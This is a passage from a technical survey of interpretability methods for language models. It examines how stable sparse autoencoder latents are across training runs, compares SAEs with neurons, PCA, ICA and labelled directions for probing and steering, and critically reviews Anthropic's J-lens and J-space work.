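The smaller SAEs preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, with a modest gap at 5 million activations. They also scored close to the reference on single-latent probing and sometimes higher on auto-interpretability. None of these measures showed that 98% of the BatchTopK latents lacked a close match.

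Having the same partner in both matchings was a weak form of agreement. In one such pair, with a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the description of the smaller SAE's latent was about medical words, while its partner's was about mathematical expressions and code. Only the pairs with high cosines had matching descriptions. Song and colleagues found the same trend in their TopK SAEs. A language model rated the similarity of paired descriptions from 1 to 10, and the average rating was 1.7 for pairs with cosines around 0.1 and 8.3 for pairs above 0.58.

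### Sets of latents that change with the context

Even a latent that recurs in every run may be an unreliable sign of its concept. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) studied how the whole set of latents active on a word changes with context. If latents stood for independent properties, "yellow shovel" should activate all the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow".

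They measured the share of a word's latents that disappear when the word appears in a phrase. Suppose latents 12, 40, 77 and 93 are active on "shovel" alone, and latents 12, 40, 105 and 210 are active on "shovel" in "yellow shovel". Latents 77 and 93 have disappeared, which is half of the original four. The Jaccard similarity (intersection over union) is 2/6, or 0.33, because two of the six distinct latents are active in both cases.

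In a toy model with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the original latents, as expected. In language models, adding adjectives to a noun removed more of the noun's active latents than one would expect from how little people think the concept changes. A TopK SAE has to drop latents when new ones become active, because it fixes the number of active latents, but other types of SAE also showed the effect.

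This instability occurs between inputs in a single SAE, so it has a different cause from disagreement between seeds. The network itself may represent a shovel differently after the word "yellow", in which case the SAE correctly reflects the change. Either way, a researcher who infers from an inactive latent that the concept is absent could be wrong.

### Three explanations for unstable directions

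Unstable directions may be artifacts of the random start that training never moved to anything meaningful, but this explanation only partly fits the effect of longer training. In the GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable share fell early on and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. The unstable directions also shared a pattern across runs, since a linear classifier trained to recognise them in one run did almost as well on another run's directions.

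Another explanation is that the network has many more features than the SAE has latents, and each run finds a different sample of them. On this view, an unstable latent can be a real feature that other runs missed because they had too few latents. The theory of atomic features predicts this for rare features, and rare latents are less stable. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average cosine between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent.

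They also reproduced the effect with planted features. When an SAE had 80 latents for 800 features, the average cosine was 0.60 between runs and 0.75 with the true features. Many latents were therefore closer to some true feature than to anything in another run. When an SAE had too many latents, 160 for 80 features, recovery was 0.95 but agreement between runs was only 0.77. Part of that gap arises because 80 good latents are enough for a high recovery score, while the agreement score averages over all 160.

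This explanation is consistent with overlap falling as dictionaries get wider. A wider SAE has room for more of the stock of features, but the added latents go to rarer features, of which there may be many more than the SAE can hold. The percentage of latents that are shared can therefore fall while the number of shared latents grows.

A third possibility is that the runs find the same subspace but choose different directions within it. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). With signed coefficients, both pairs can reconstruct every vector in the plane, and the data may not favour either. The best cosine between them is 0.71, so the directions would just count as matching under the usual threshold of 0.7. In larger subspaces, even the closest directions can fall below that threshold, and the latents would then count as unstable.

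Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether such a subspace is enough to cause instability. They planted 80 directions across 32 dimensions and another 20 within a single plane, then trained TopK SAEs with different seeds. The first 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The runs recovered the plane but represented it with different axes, much as an SAE has to represent the circle of weekdays with some set of axes.

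In GPT-2, the space spanned by one run's unstable directions accounted for another run's unstable directions almost as well as for its own. However, this "low-rank" subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768 (59% to 65%), compared with about 620 for the stable directions. A random subspace of that size already contains around 60% of any vector's squared length. There were also about five times as many stable directions, so they would fill the space more evenly even if both sets were random. Comparing the unstable directions with the same number of directions drawn from the activations' covariance would show how much of the overlap is specific to unstable directions.

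Lim and colleagues asked whether stable latents might also be arbitrary axes that happen to pass the threshold. In the example where the two planes' axes are 45 degrees apart, projections onto the closest axes would have a correlation of about 0.71 if the two coordinates varied independently and with equal variance. The stable latents in their SAEs had a median correlation of 0.90 with their best matches and at most 0.03 with their next-best matches.

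Directions in crowded parts of the dictionary were more stable. The researchers had also expected these to be less stable, because other directions nearby could take their place. A latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often it was active. These results make it unlikely that stable latents are interchangeable axes, but they do not show what the unstable ones are.

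### What unstable latents contribute

All three explanations have to account for how little the unstable latents affect the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted groups of latents from the reconstruction and measured the effect on explained variance and on the model's next-token loss. They deleted four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Deleting the unstable latents still had only a small effect on either measure, much smaller than the effect of deleting the stable ones.

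The stable latents also make up most of the dictionary's activity. They are 52% of the 16,384 latents, and each is active on 0.44% of tokens on average, so about 38 of the 64 latents active on an average token are stable. Only about three are unstable. Stable latents therefore carry most of the signal partly because more of them are active, although the comparison of deletions shows that they also matter more individually.

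Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs of the original size from the rest. After brief further training, an SAE built from the directions most likely to recur explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and one built from the least likely explained much less. Descriptions of unstable latents contained the word "substring" more often than those of stable latents (39% against 11%) and "phrase" less often (4% against 32%).

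This is what we would expect if unstable latents were artifacts, but other explanations are possible. A rare feature contributes little to an average over ordinary text, even if it is decisive on the few inputs that activate it. A subspace that holds minor information about spelling and punctuation would also contribute little, however the SAE divided it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to delete unstable latents on the inputs that activate them and compare the damage with the damage from random perturbations of the same size.

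When Gerasimov and colleagues further trained the SAE built from stable directions, some of its directions became less likely to recur. Training to reconstruct activations can therefore favour unstable directions, which suggests that they have some use and is a further difficulty for the artifact explanation. The evidence best fits a mixture of rare features and arbitrary axes, but nobody has yet measured the proportions in a language model.

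### Agreement that comes from a shared bias

Two training runs can find the same directions because they share a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind researchers that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same random seed. Earlier work had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and its success probably depended on the shared seed.

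The study of data quantity may have a similar problem. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of matched latents, and two of them have the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same values. If they did, some of the agreement on partners at 5 million activations could come from those shared starting values, and the 2.2% of shared latents might be even lower with independent seeds.

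The runs compared by Paulo and Belrose, by Lim and colleagues and by Gerasimov and colleagues also used the same training data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues say probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. Data order can't fully explain the agreement, because when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply over a wide range of thresholds. Auto-interpretability scores could still be high for the random network, so recurrence across seeds revealed a difference between the trained and random networks that those scores can miss.

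Restarting latents that have stopped being active, a common step in SAE training, can temporarily increase agreement between runs. In Liu's experiments, it raised the MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, compared with the 0.73 that ordinary training approached after 1,000 epochs. The score then fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts. One common method points the restarted latents at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, which may be much the same in every run.

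Recurring directions can also lack any known meaning. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found a large group of very rarely active latents that nearly all had the same encoder direction. The direction appeared again in runs with other seeds, but the author could not interpret it.

Restricting what an SAE can learn can also raise agreement. *Aligned Training* (2026) forces each latent's encoder row and decoder direction to have a dot product of 1, and with this constraint TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B agreed more closely throughout training. The constraint may well help them find better directions, but the higher agreement alone doesn't show this, because two SAEs with decoders frozen at the same random values would agree perfectly.

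The number of active latents may also bias agreement between runs. Three of the studies found more agreement at lower values of k, although Song and colleagues found that agreement also falls when k is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that when L0 is too low, directions that mix correlated features give the best reconstruction. If every run learns similar mixtures, the dictionaries can agree closely on wrong directions. Training with another seed at the same L0 would not reveal this error, but comparing dictionaries trained at different values of L0 might.

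## Comparison with neurons, principal components and labelled directions

A direction that recurs in every training run may still be no better than one from a much simpler method. A comparison with random directions can't show this, because they capture so little of the variance that almost any direction fitted to the activations will beat them. Researchers who claim that an SAE has found the network's own features therefore also need to compare it with simpler methods fitted to the same data.

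### The rival methods

Individual neurons are the easiest alternative to obtain, because they are coordinates the network already has. They are most promising inside an MLP block, where the nonlinearity creates a privileged basis. Principal components take little more work, but they are all perpendicular, there can be no more of them than the activation space has dimensions, and they are chosen only by how much variance they explain.

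Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions whose projections are as statistically independent as possible. If two sparse features are independent, perpendicular and equally strong, the variance is the same in every direction of their plane, so principal component analysis (PCA) cannot identify the features' own directions. ICA can, by finding the least Gaussian projections, because a direction halfway between the features has only half the excess kurtosis of either one. Standard ICA finds at most d directions, which is too few if the network uses superposition.

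With labelled examples, researchers can use the difference in means. If n₊ activations h⁺ come from texts with the concept and n₋ activations h⁻ from texts without it, the direction is

w = (1/n₊) Σ h⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ h⁻

For example, if two French texts have activations (3, 1) and (5, 1) and two English texts have (1, 1) and (1, 3), the means are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and their difference is w = (3, −1). Researchers usually scale w to length one before using it for detection or steering.

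### Early comparisons without labels

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023; conference version Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs with neurons, PCA, ICA and random directions. They scored 150 directions per method for interpretability in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, using GPT-4 to describe each direction and GPT-3.5 to simulate its activations. The SAE's latents scored far higher than the alternatives in early layers, but ICA was about level at layer 4, and the SAE's advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer. The raw coordinates of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions.

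ICA was the best of the alternatives even though it had much less data. In a comment on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, a post announcing the paper, one of the researchers put the difference at 10 to 50 times. The researcher added that more data might not have helped much, since ICA has no room for rare features.

An earlier post from the project, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, checked whether the latents scored well only because of their activation threshold, which removes weak and noisy activations. Without the threshold, the SAE's directions still scored higher than neurons and random directions in an MLP layer. Adding a threshold to the random directions didn't noticeably raise their scores. In the same layer, roughly the first 30 of 2,048 principal components were highly interpretable, and later ones were no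 better than neurons. PCA's average therefore depends on how many components the researchers test.

The post also found a flaw in the score. In the residual stream, the latents scored higher than the raw coordinates on strongly activating texts and on random texts separately, but not when the score combined both. Some coordinates stayed high throughout a passage full of numbers, so a description such as "numeric values" distinguished that passage from random text without predicting how the coordinate's value varied within it.

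Cunningham and colleagues also tested how the directions affect the output. They used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob", and moved the activations towards those for a sentence with another name. In Pythia-410M, the SAE needed fewer and smaller changes than PCA to bring the output equally close to its target. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. The comparison did not include neurons or ICA.

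### MLP neurons as a basis for circuits

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from MLP neurons need not be far larger than those built from SAE features. A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a behaviour. Earlier studies had often used SAEs to trace circuits, on the assumption that neurons would need far larger ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". The measure m is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two verbs.

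To test a circuit C, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the difference in the full model and m(∅) is the difference with every unit fixed. Completeness is the same ratio when they fix the circuit's units and leave the others free, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 in the full model and 0 with everything fixed. A circuit that keeps 3.6 has a faithfulness of 0.9, and if the remaining units keep 0.4, its completeness is 0.1. A basis is sparse in this sense if a few units come close to both ideals.

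About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores, similar to circuits of SAE latents. One neuron at two token positions counts as two. Results on two Gemma 2 models were similar.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs for two reasons. First, researchers had used the coordinates of the MLP block's output as the neuron baseline. These coordinates are not a privileged basis, because a final matrix multiplication has mixed the neurons. Using the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, researchers had chosen units with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path between two activations and can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs by replacing it with RelP, which treats the nonlinearities as fixed multipliers and needs only one gradient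 computation.

Small circuits are therefore not evidence that SAE directions are closer to the network's own features than neurons are. They also don't show that each neuron has one meaning. One neuron in the agreement circuit takes negative values on English plural subjects and positive values on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Still, single neurons can have clear effects. For most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing the activation of one neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

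### Probing with limited or flawed data

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE latents help classifiers detect concepts. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. For comparison, they applied five baseline methods to the model's original activations, including logistic regression, PCA followed by regression, and a small neural network.

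The researchers measured whether adding SAE probes to a "quiver" of available methods improved test scores. They used validation data to choose a method for each task, because choosing the best SAE probe by its test score would have favoured the SAEs. With plentiful, balanced data, SAE probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered average performance.

They had expected SAEs to do better in four harder settings, where a basis of meaningful latents might make up for poor data:

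- few training examples (from 2 to 1,024)
- unbalanced classes, with 5% to 95% positive examples
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
- test texts that differ from the training texts, for example because they are in another language

SAE probes gave no average improvement in the first three settings and often did worse than logistic regression in the fourth. In the last two settings, validation data would have misled the choice of probe, so the researchers compared a fixed SAE probe directly with logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad, because the latent scored only 0.64 on French translations and was never active on the French phrase.

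The strength of the baseline mattered here too. When both used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this share to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine information from several tokens. An earlier report found a small SAE advantage with both methods using the whole text, but its baseline took the maximum of each raw coordinate, which works poorly when the coordinates have no special meaning.

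These results concern the latents' activations more than their decoder directions, since even SAEs with frozen decoders do fairly well at probing.

### Steering with labelled directions

Steering and editing do test the decoder. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built supervised dictionaries for the same name-completion task that Cunningham and colleagues had used, this time in GPT-2 Small. They described each sentence by its repeated name, its other name and the order of the two. The vector for each value v of one of these attributes is

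u(v) = (mean activation of sentences with value v) − (mean activation of all sentences)

They changed v to v′ by replacing h with h − u(v) + u(v′). The overall mean cancels, so the edit adds the difference in means between the two groups of sentences. The edited model's predictions matched the correct counterfactual predictions more than 80% of the time.

SAEs trained on the task's own sentences could alter the order of the names and, to a small extent, the non-repeated name, but they needed more changes to do so. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more. A greedy search chose latents separately for each sentence, whatever they meant, so the SAEs weren't penalised for dividing the task into unfamiliar concepts. The SAEs trained on web text did only about as well as frozen-decoder SAEs trained on the task's sentences. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively,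 so better training might have narrowed the gap.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison on a much larger scale, with 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The difference in means, computed from 144 examples per concept, beat SAEs at detection and steering. The concepts came from the published descriptions of the SAEs' own latents, which should have favoured the SAEs. But if a description was wrong, the benchmark tested the latent on a concept it did not represent.

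Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found evidence that labels were part of the problem. They matched latents to the topic tags of Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", removed latents with little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches. These latents steered almost as well as the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning, though not as well as prompting the model. This shows that some latents are much better than their automatic descriptions suggested, but it doesn't overturn the average result, because keeping only the best matches restricts the test to concepts that the SAE represents well.

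### Fifteen dictionaries in an astronomical model

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared SAEs with simpler methods on a physical quantity. The model, AION-1, receives images of galaxies and a map of where the survey's software detected a source. Moving this map by 25 pixels while leaving the image unchanged reduced the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79%.

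Kendiukhov tried to undo the error by adding a vector to the 768-dimensional activations at block 6, and defined recovery as the share of the lost brightness that the vector restored. If the estimate fell from 6.71 to 1.55, a vector that raised it to 4.13 would have 50% recovery. The difference-in-means vector was the average activation with the correct map minus the average with the displaced one. For each SAE, Kendiukhov built a vector from the latents that responded most selectively to the correct map, so the SAE vectors used the same labels as the difference in means. All the vectors, including a random control, had the same length.

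The 15 BatchTopK SAEs covered three widths and three values of k, with two additional seeds for each width at k = 32. These are their recoveries in percent:

| Method | k = 16 | k = 32 (each seed) | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 2,048 latents | 38.7 | 62.8, 63.9, 45.5 | 63.0 |
| SAE, 8,192 latents | 37.4 | 31.5, 26.0, 34.2 | 53.5 |
| SAE, 32,768 latents | 74.7 | 54.2, 69.7, 52.2 | 36.4 |
| PCA | 68.1 | 72.4 | 73.4 |

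Only two of the 15 SAEs beat the difference in means, which recovered 64.3%, and only one beat PCA at the same k. All 15 beat the random control, which recovered 13.4%, so a study that used only that control would have reported a clear success for every SAE.

Changing only the seed moved recovery by up to 18.4 percentage points, more than the gap between the median SAE (52.2%) and the difference in means. The best SAE was trained with only one seed, so its lead over PCA could easily be luck. Training on this hardware was not exactly repeatable, so some of the variation may come from the computation rather than the seed.

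Reconstruction accuracy did not predict which SAEs would steer well. The SAE with the most accurate reconstruction left 2.3% of the variance unexplained and recovered 53.5% of the brightness, while the SAE that steered best left 6.7% unexplained. At k = 32, the SAE with 8,192 latents left 3.2% unexplained, compared with 24.2% for PCA. The SAE could choose a different 32 directions for each input, though Kendiukhov calls the comparison like-for-like.

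Kendiukhov measured all these recoveries at a strength fixed in advance. At higher strengths, the random control reached 48%, so a large recovery there would be little evidence about the direction. Kendiukhov tested only one layer and chose latents by how selectively they respond. Choosing them by their measured effect on the output might have given the SAEs better results.

### What losing to a labelled direction shows

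Defenders of SAEs can reply that SAEs are meant to discover concepts nobody has labelled. The difference in means requires knowing the concept in advance, and on that concept it can beat even a real feature. Suppose the labelled concept adds 1 to one feature and 0.5 to another, and later layers use their sum. The difference in means then points along (1, 0.5). A step of length one in that direction raises the sum by 1.34, while the same step along the first feature's direction, (1, 0), raises it by only 1, even though that direction is exactly right for the feature.

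Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even the network's true features might give a probe only a small advantage. Losing to a labelled direction is therefore not evidence that an SAE direction is an artifact, though it weakens the argument that SAEs must have found the right directions because they steer or classify well. This defence doesn't apply to comparisons with neurons, PCA and ICA, which also need no labels to find their directions. If an SAE only matches them, that is not evidence that its dictionary found anything more.

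The evidence on whether SAEs are good at discovery is mixed. Makelov and colleagues found a part of GPT-2 Small that carries both names in a sentence, and both affect the output. Their SAEs learned many latents for the non-repeated names but few for the repeated ones, whose vectors had a slightly different length. When they shrank the vectors for the non-repeated names, latents for the repeated ones appeared. So an SAE can miss a concept that the network uses because another concept is slightly stronger.

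Latents did help Kantamneni and colleagues find flaws in two datasets. A latent for ungrammatical sentences led them to errors in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammaticality judgements. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels checked, and on those examples the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. Another latent, active mainly on punctuation, revealed that AI-written texts in a different dataset tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space. Logistic regression could expose both flaws too, but the researchers tried it only after finding them with the latents. A fairer test of discovery would give each method to people who don't know what is wrong with the data.

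## All the checks on one set of directions: Anthropic's J-space

Finding a direction for a named concept usually takes labelled examples. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced a method that doesn't need them, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. The J-lens gives every token in a model's vocabulary a direction at every layer, based on how activations affect the probability that the model will produce that token. Gurnee and colleagues report that a few of these directions at a time carry the concepts a model reasons with, although the directions account for little of the variance. Most of their experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they give each layer's position as a percentage of the model's depth.

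### One direction for each token

A Jacobian is a matrix of partial derivatives. It describes how a small change in each entry of an input changes each entry of an output. Here the input is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and the output is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one, t′. The J-lens averages this matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = mean of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

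The model's unembedding matrix turns the final activation into a score for each token. If u is the row of that matrix for one token, the token's J-lens vector is

v = Jᵀu

Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. Suppose u = (1, 0), and the first row of the Jacobian is (1, 2) in one context and (1, −2) in another. In each context, that row is the most effective direction for raising the token's score. The J-lens vector is the average of the two rows, (1, 0), which raises the score equally in both contexts.

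To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J, apply the model's final normalisation and unembedding, and rank the tokens by score. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranks high in the middle layers, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The method has no random starting values, so two fits can differ only in their prompts. Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 prompts were enough to outperform older lenses, and that more prompts helped only modestly. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found a difference between early and late layers of Qwen3-VL-8B with a single prompt, and nearly the same pattern with 100 prompts as with 1,000. This stability is weaker evidence than agreement between SAEs, because an average converges with enough data whether or not it describes anything the network uses. The average may also depend on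 a small part of the text. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the largest Jacobians were concentrated in a few pairs of positions, and proposed discarding the rest as noise.

### Why the J-space is not a subspace

The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors usually span the whole space, so enough of them can be combined to match any activation exactly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of all sums of at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where k is usually no more than 25. Each choice of k vectors gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of all these cones.

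The name "J-space" has misled some readers. As a commenter on *A Global Workspace in Language Models* pointed out, the J-space isn't a vector space. For example, if k is 1 and the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the J-space consists of two rays. Neither the sum of the vectors, (1, 1), nor the negative of the first, (−1, 0), lies on either ray. An activation's "J-space component" is the nearest point on any of the cones, which gradient pursuit finds approximately.

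An appendix proposes a way to compare two such spaces. If d_F(x) is the distance from an activation x to the nearest point of a space F, the distance between F and another space G is

Δ(F, G) = √( mean of (d_F(x) − d_G(x))² )

A one-sided version counts only the activations that G approximates worse than F does, so it is zero if G contains F. Gurnee and colleagues report no measured values for either version and do not apply them to random or SAE dictionaries. Their formula for d_F projects onto the full span of k vectors, so it allows negative coefficients, which the J-space does not.

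The measure would be a poor test of whether two dictionaries contain the same features, because it compares only the size of their errors. Suppose all activations have length 1, and the J-space explains 14% of every activation's squared length while a random dictionary explains 8%. The errors are √0.86 = 0.93 and √0.92 = 0.96, so the distance is only 0.03. Two dictionaries with equal errors on every activation would have a distance of zero even if they captured different parts of the activations.

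### Occupancy and explained variance

Occupancy, the crossing point between the J-lens and random curves, is near zero in the first third of the layers. It then rises to a median of about 25 and stays there from about 38% to 92% of the depth, a band Gurnee and colleagues call the workspace. With k equal to the median occupancy, the J-lens vectors explain more variance than a random set of the same size, but never by more than 10%.

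The J-space paper doesn't specify how the random set was drawn. Another of its experiments uses isotropic directions and a third uses a covariance-matched baseline, so either is possible here. If the set was isotropic, some of the excess may exist only because J-lens vectors lie closer to the high-variance axes than the random directions do.

The 10% limit is also ambiguous. In one passage it refers to the excess over random directions, and in another to the total variance that the J-space component explains. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 25 directions from a random set of 100,000 would explain 8% to 9% of the variance, so the two readings could differ by a factor of two. The corresponding sizes for Claude are not public.

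The J-lens set also probably has fewer distinct directions than an independently drawn random set, because the vocabulary contains near-duplicates such as "limit", "Limit" and "limits". In the early layers, the vectors nearly all lie in a small subspace, so the lens could show an occupancy near zero because it fails to detect content that the activations contain. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both this possibility and the possibility that the activations lack such content.

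They therefore looked for a change at the same depth without using the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", they replaced the embedding of the country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This is evidence of a real change in processing, but the transition had already begun to sharpen around layer 21. Activation plateaus in GPT-2 also become flatter with each layer, so sharper transitions at greater depth are not enough on their own to show that a workspace starts there.

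An occupancy of 25 also doesn't mean 25 separate ideas, because many J-lens vectors can represent one shared category. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were among the top 25 lens readings in at least one workspace layer, and one or two at a single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read.

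### Random and rotated directions in the weights

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the network's weights act differently on J-lens vectors than on other directions. They passed each vector through the next MLP block and divided the length of the output by the median output length for isotropic random directions. This ratio, the MLP gain, was near 1 in the early layers and rose to about 10 in the workspace. The output directions of individual neurons in the preceding layer had a gain near 1 throughout.

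Part of the gain may come from how the vectors are computed. The Jacobian includes the effect of the next MLP block, so J-lens vectors lean towards the directions that this block amplifies. For example, suppose a block multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0, then adds the result to its input. If a token's vector after the block is (0.71, 0.71), its vector before the block is proportional to (4, 1). The block's gain is 1 for the direction (0.71, 0.71) and 1.37 for the direction (4, 1), even though the block does nothing specific to the token.

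Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) give a related explanation in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They show that the J-lens favours what they call coherent features, which resemble the directions along which small perturbations grow most through the network. They say this preference accounts for earlier results, whether or not it has anything to do with a workspace. In open models, the J-lens found coherent features more effectively than standard baselines did.

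SAE latents are a partial check, since their directions do not come from the Jacobian. The latents most closely aligned with the J-space had the highest gain, which was higher than that of the J-lens vectors in the early workspace layers. The least aligned half had a gain near 1. However, Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to sort the latents, so the comparison is not fully independent.

The paper also compared how attention heads treat the J-lens vectors and a randomly rotated copy of them. It scored each head by how strongly it amplifies a set of directions and how well it keeps them distinguishable. The best 1% of heads for the J-lens vectors scored higher on both measures than the best 1% for the rotated copy, for neuron directions or for any group of SAE latents. Rotation removes any alignment the network learned, but also any that comes from computing the vectors through the weights,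 so this comparison can't separate the two. Fitting the lens to an untrained network could, but the paper reports no such test.

Switching off the selected heads had a larger effect than switching off equally many random heads in the same layers. At the most affected layers, it replaced 33% of the top 25 lens tokens, compared with 14% for the random heads. It changed the next-token prediction at 5% of positions, compared with 2%. Both effects are about two and a half times those of the random heads, so these figures do not show that the heads affect the J-space selectively, although Gurnee and colleagues take them to mean that the heads act on the J-space rather than directly on the output. A more specific result came from adding a concept's J-lens vector to the prompt and asking the model what it detected. Switching off the selected heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%,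 while switching off random heads did not reduce it.

### SAEs and other lenses

Gurnee and colleagues measured how well an SAE latent aligns with the J-space by passing its decoder direction through the lens and computing the excess kurtosis of the resulting token scores. A high value means that a few tokens stand out. One latent, with a value of 20.9, had high scores for "limit" and its variants and was active on phrases such as "strictly positive". Another, with a value of 0.5, was active on the first digit of page ranges in citations. After they excluded latents that mainly predict the next token, at most about 15% of the dictionary exceeded their kurtosis baseline at any layer.

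These figures measure how much the two dictionaries overlap, not which is better. An SAE would almost certainly reconstruct activations better with the same number of directions, because it is trained to do so. That would not count against the J-space, which is supposed to hold only a small part of the activation.

Comparisons with other lenses are more direct. The logit lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer, which is equivalent to replacing J with the identity matrix. The tuned lens trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues tested these two lenses and the one based on J on six sets of prompts where the model has to compute a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

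The J-lens ranked these concepts highest on all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two and a substantial lead on four. The tuned lens did worst, because it tended to show the final answer before the model had computed it. On multi-step questions, ablating the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as ablating the direction from either other lens, but the perturbations may have differed in size.

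An outside researcher examined these results at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. The reviewer attributes the tuned lens's failure to regression picking up everything correlated with the final activation, including later steps of the computation. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger those steps. The reviewer also notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position only mildly outperform the logit lens on the paper's measures, so most of the advantage comes from including effects on later tokens.

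The paper's appendix also tests a rival to the J-lens, called the template lens, which uses no gradients. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote passages that lead up to the word. The researchers averaged the model's activations just before the word, subtracted the average for other words, and multiplied by the inverse of the covariance. On the original multi-step questions, the template lens was slightly better than the J-lens at finding the intermediate concept and slightly worse at changing the answer. It also works for names that span several tokens. Replacing Tchaikovsky's direction with Beethoven's changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Directions other than the J-lens's can therefore work, though the two methods should give similar directions when activations are Gaussian.

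### Splitting a concept into two parts

The main causal experiment starts with concept vectors computed without the lens. For each concept, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation after the request "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, which is a nonnegative sum of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the variance.

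The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they replaced the direction for its chosen item with the direction for another, using either the whole J-lens vector or one part of the concept vector. They scaled all the perturbations to the same length and counted a swap as successful if the new item reached the model's top five predictions.

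A second experiment used 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. For each intermediate concept, the researchers averaged activations over different prompts that imply it, subtracted the average over all such concepts, and split the result using 25 J-lens vectors. The J-space part held 10% to 15% of the variance. A swap counted as successful only if the answer implied by the new concept became the model's top prediction.

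| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Answering a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

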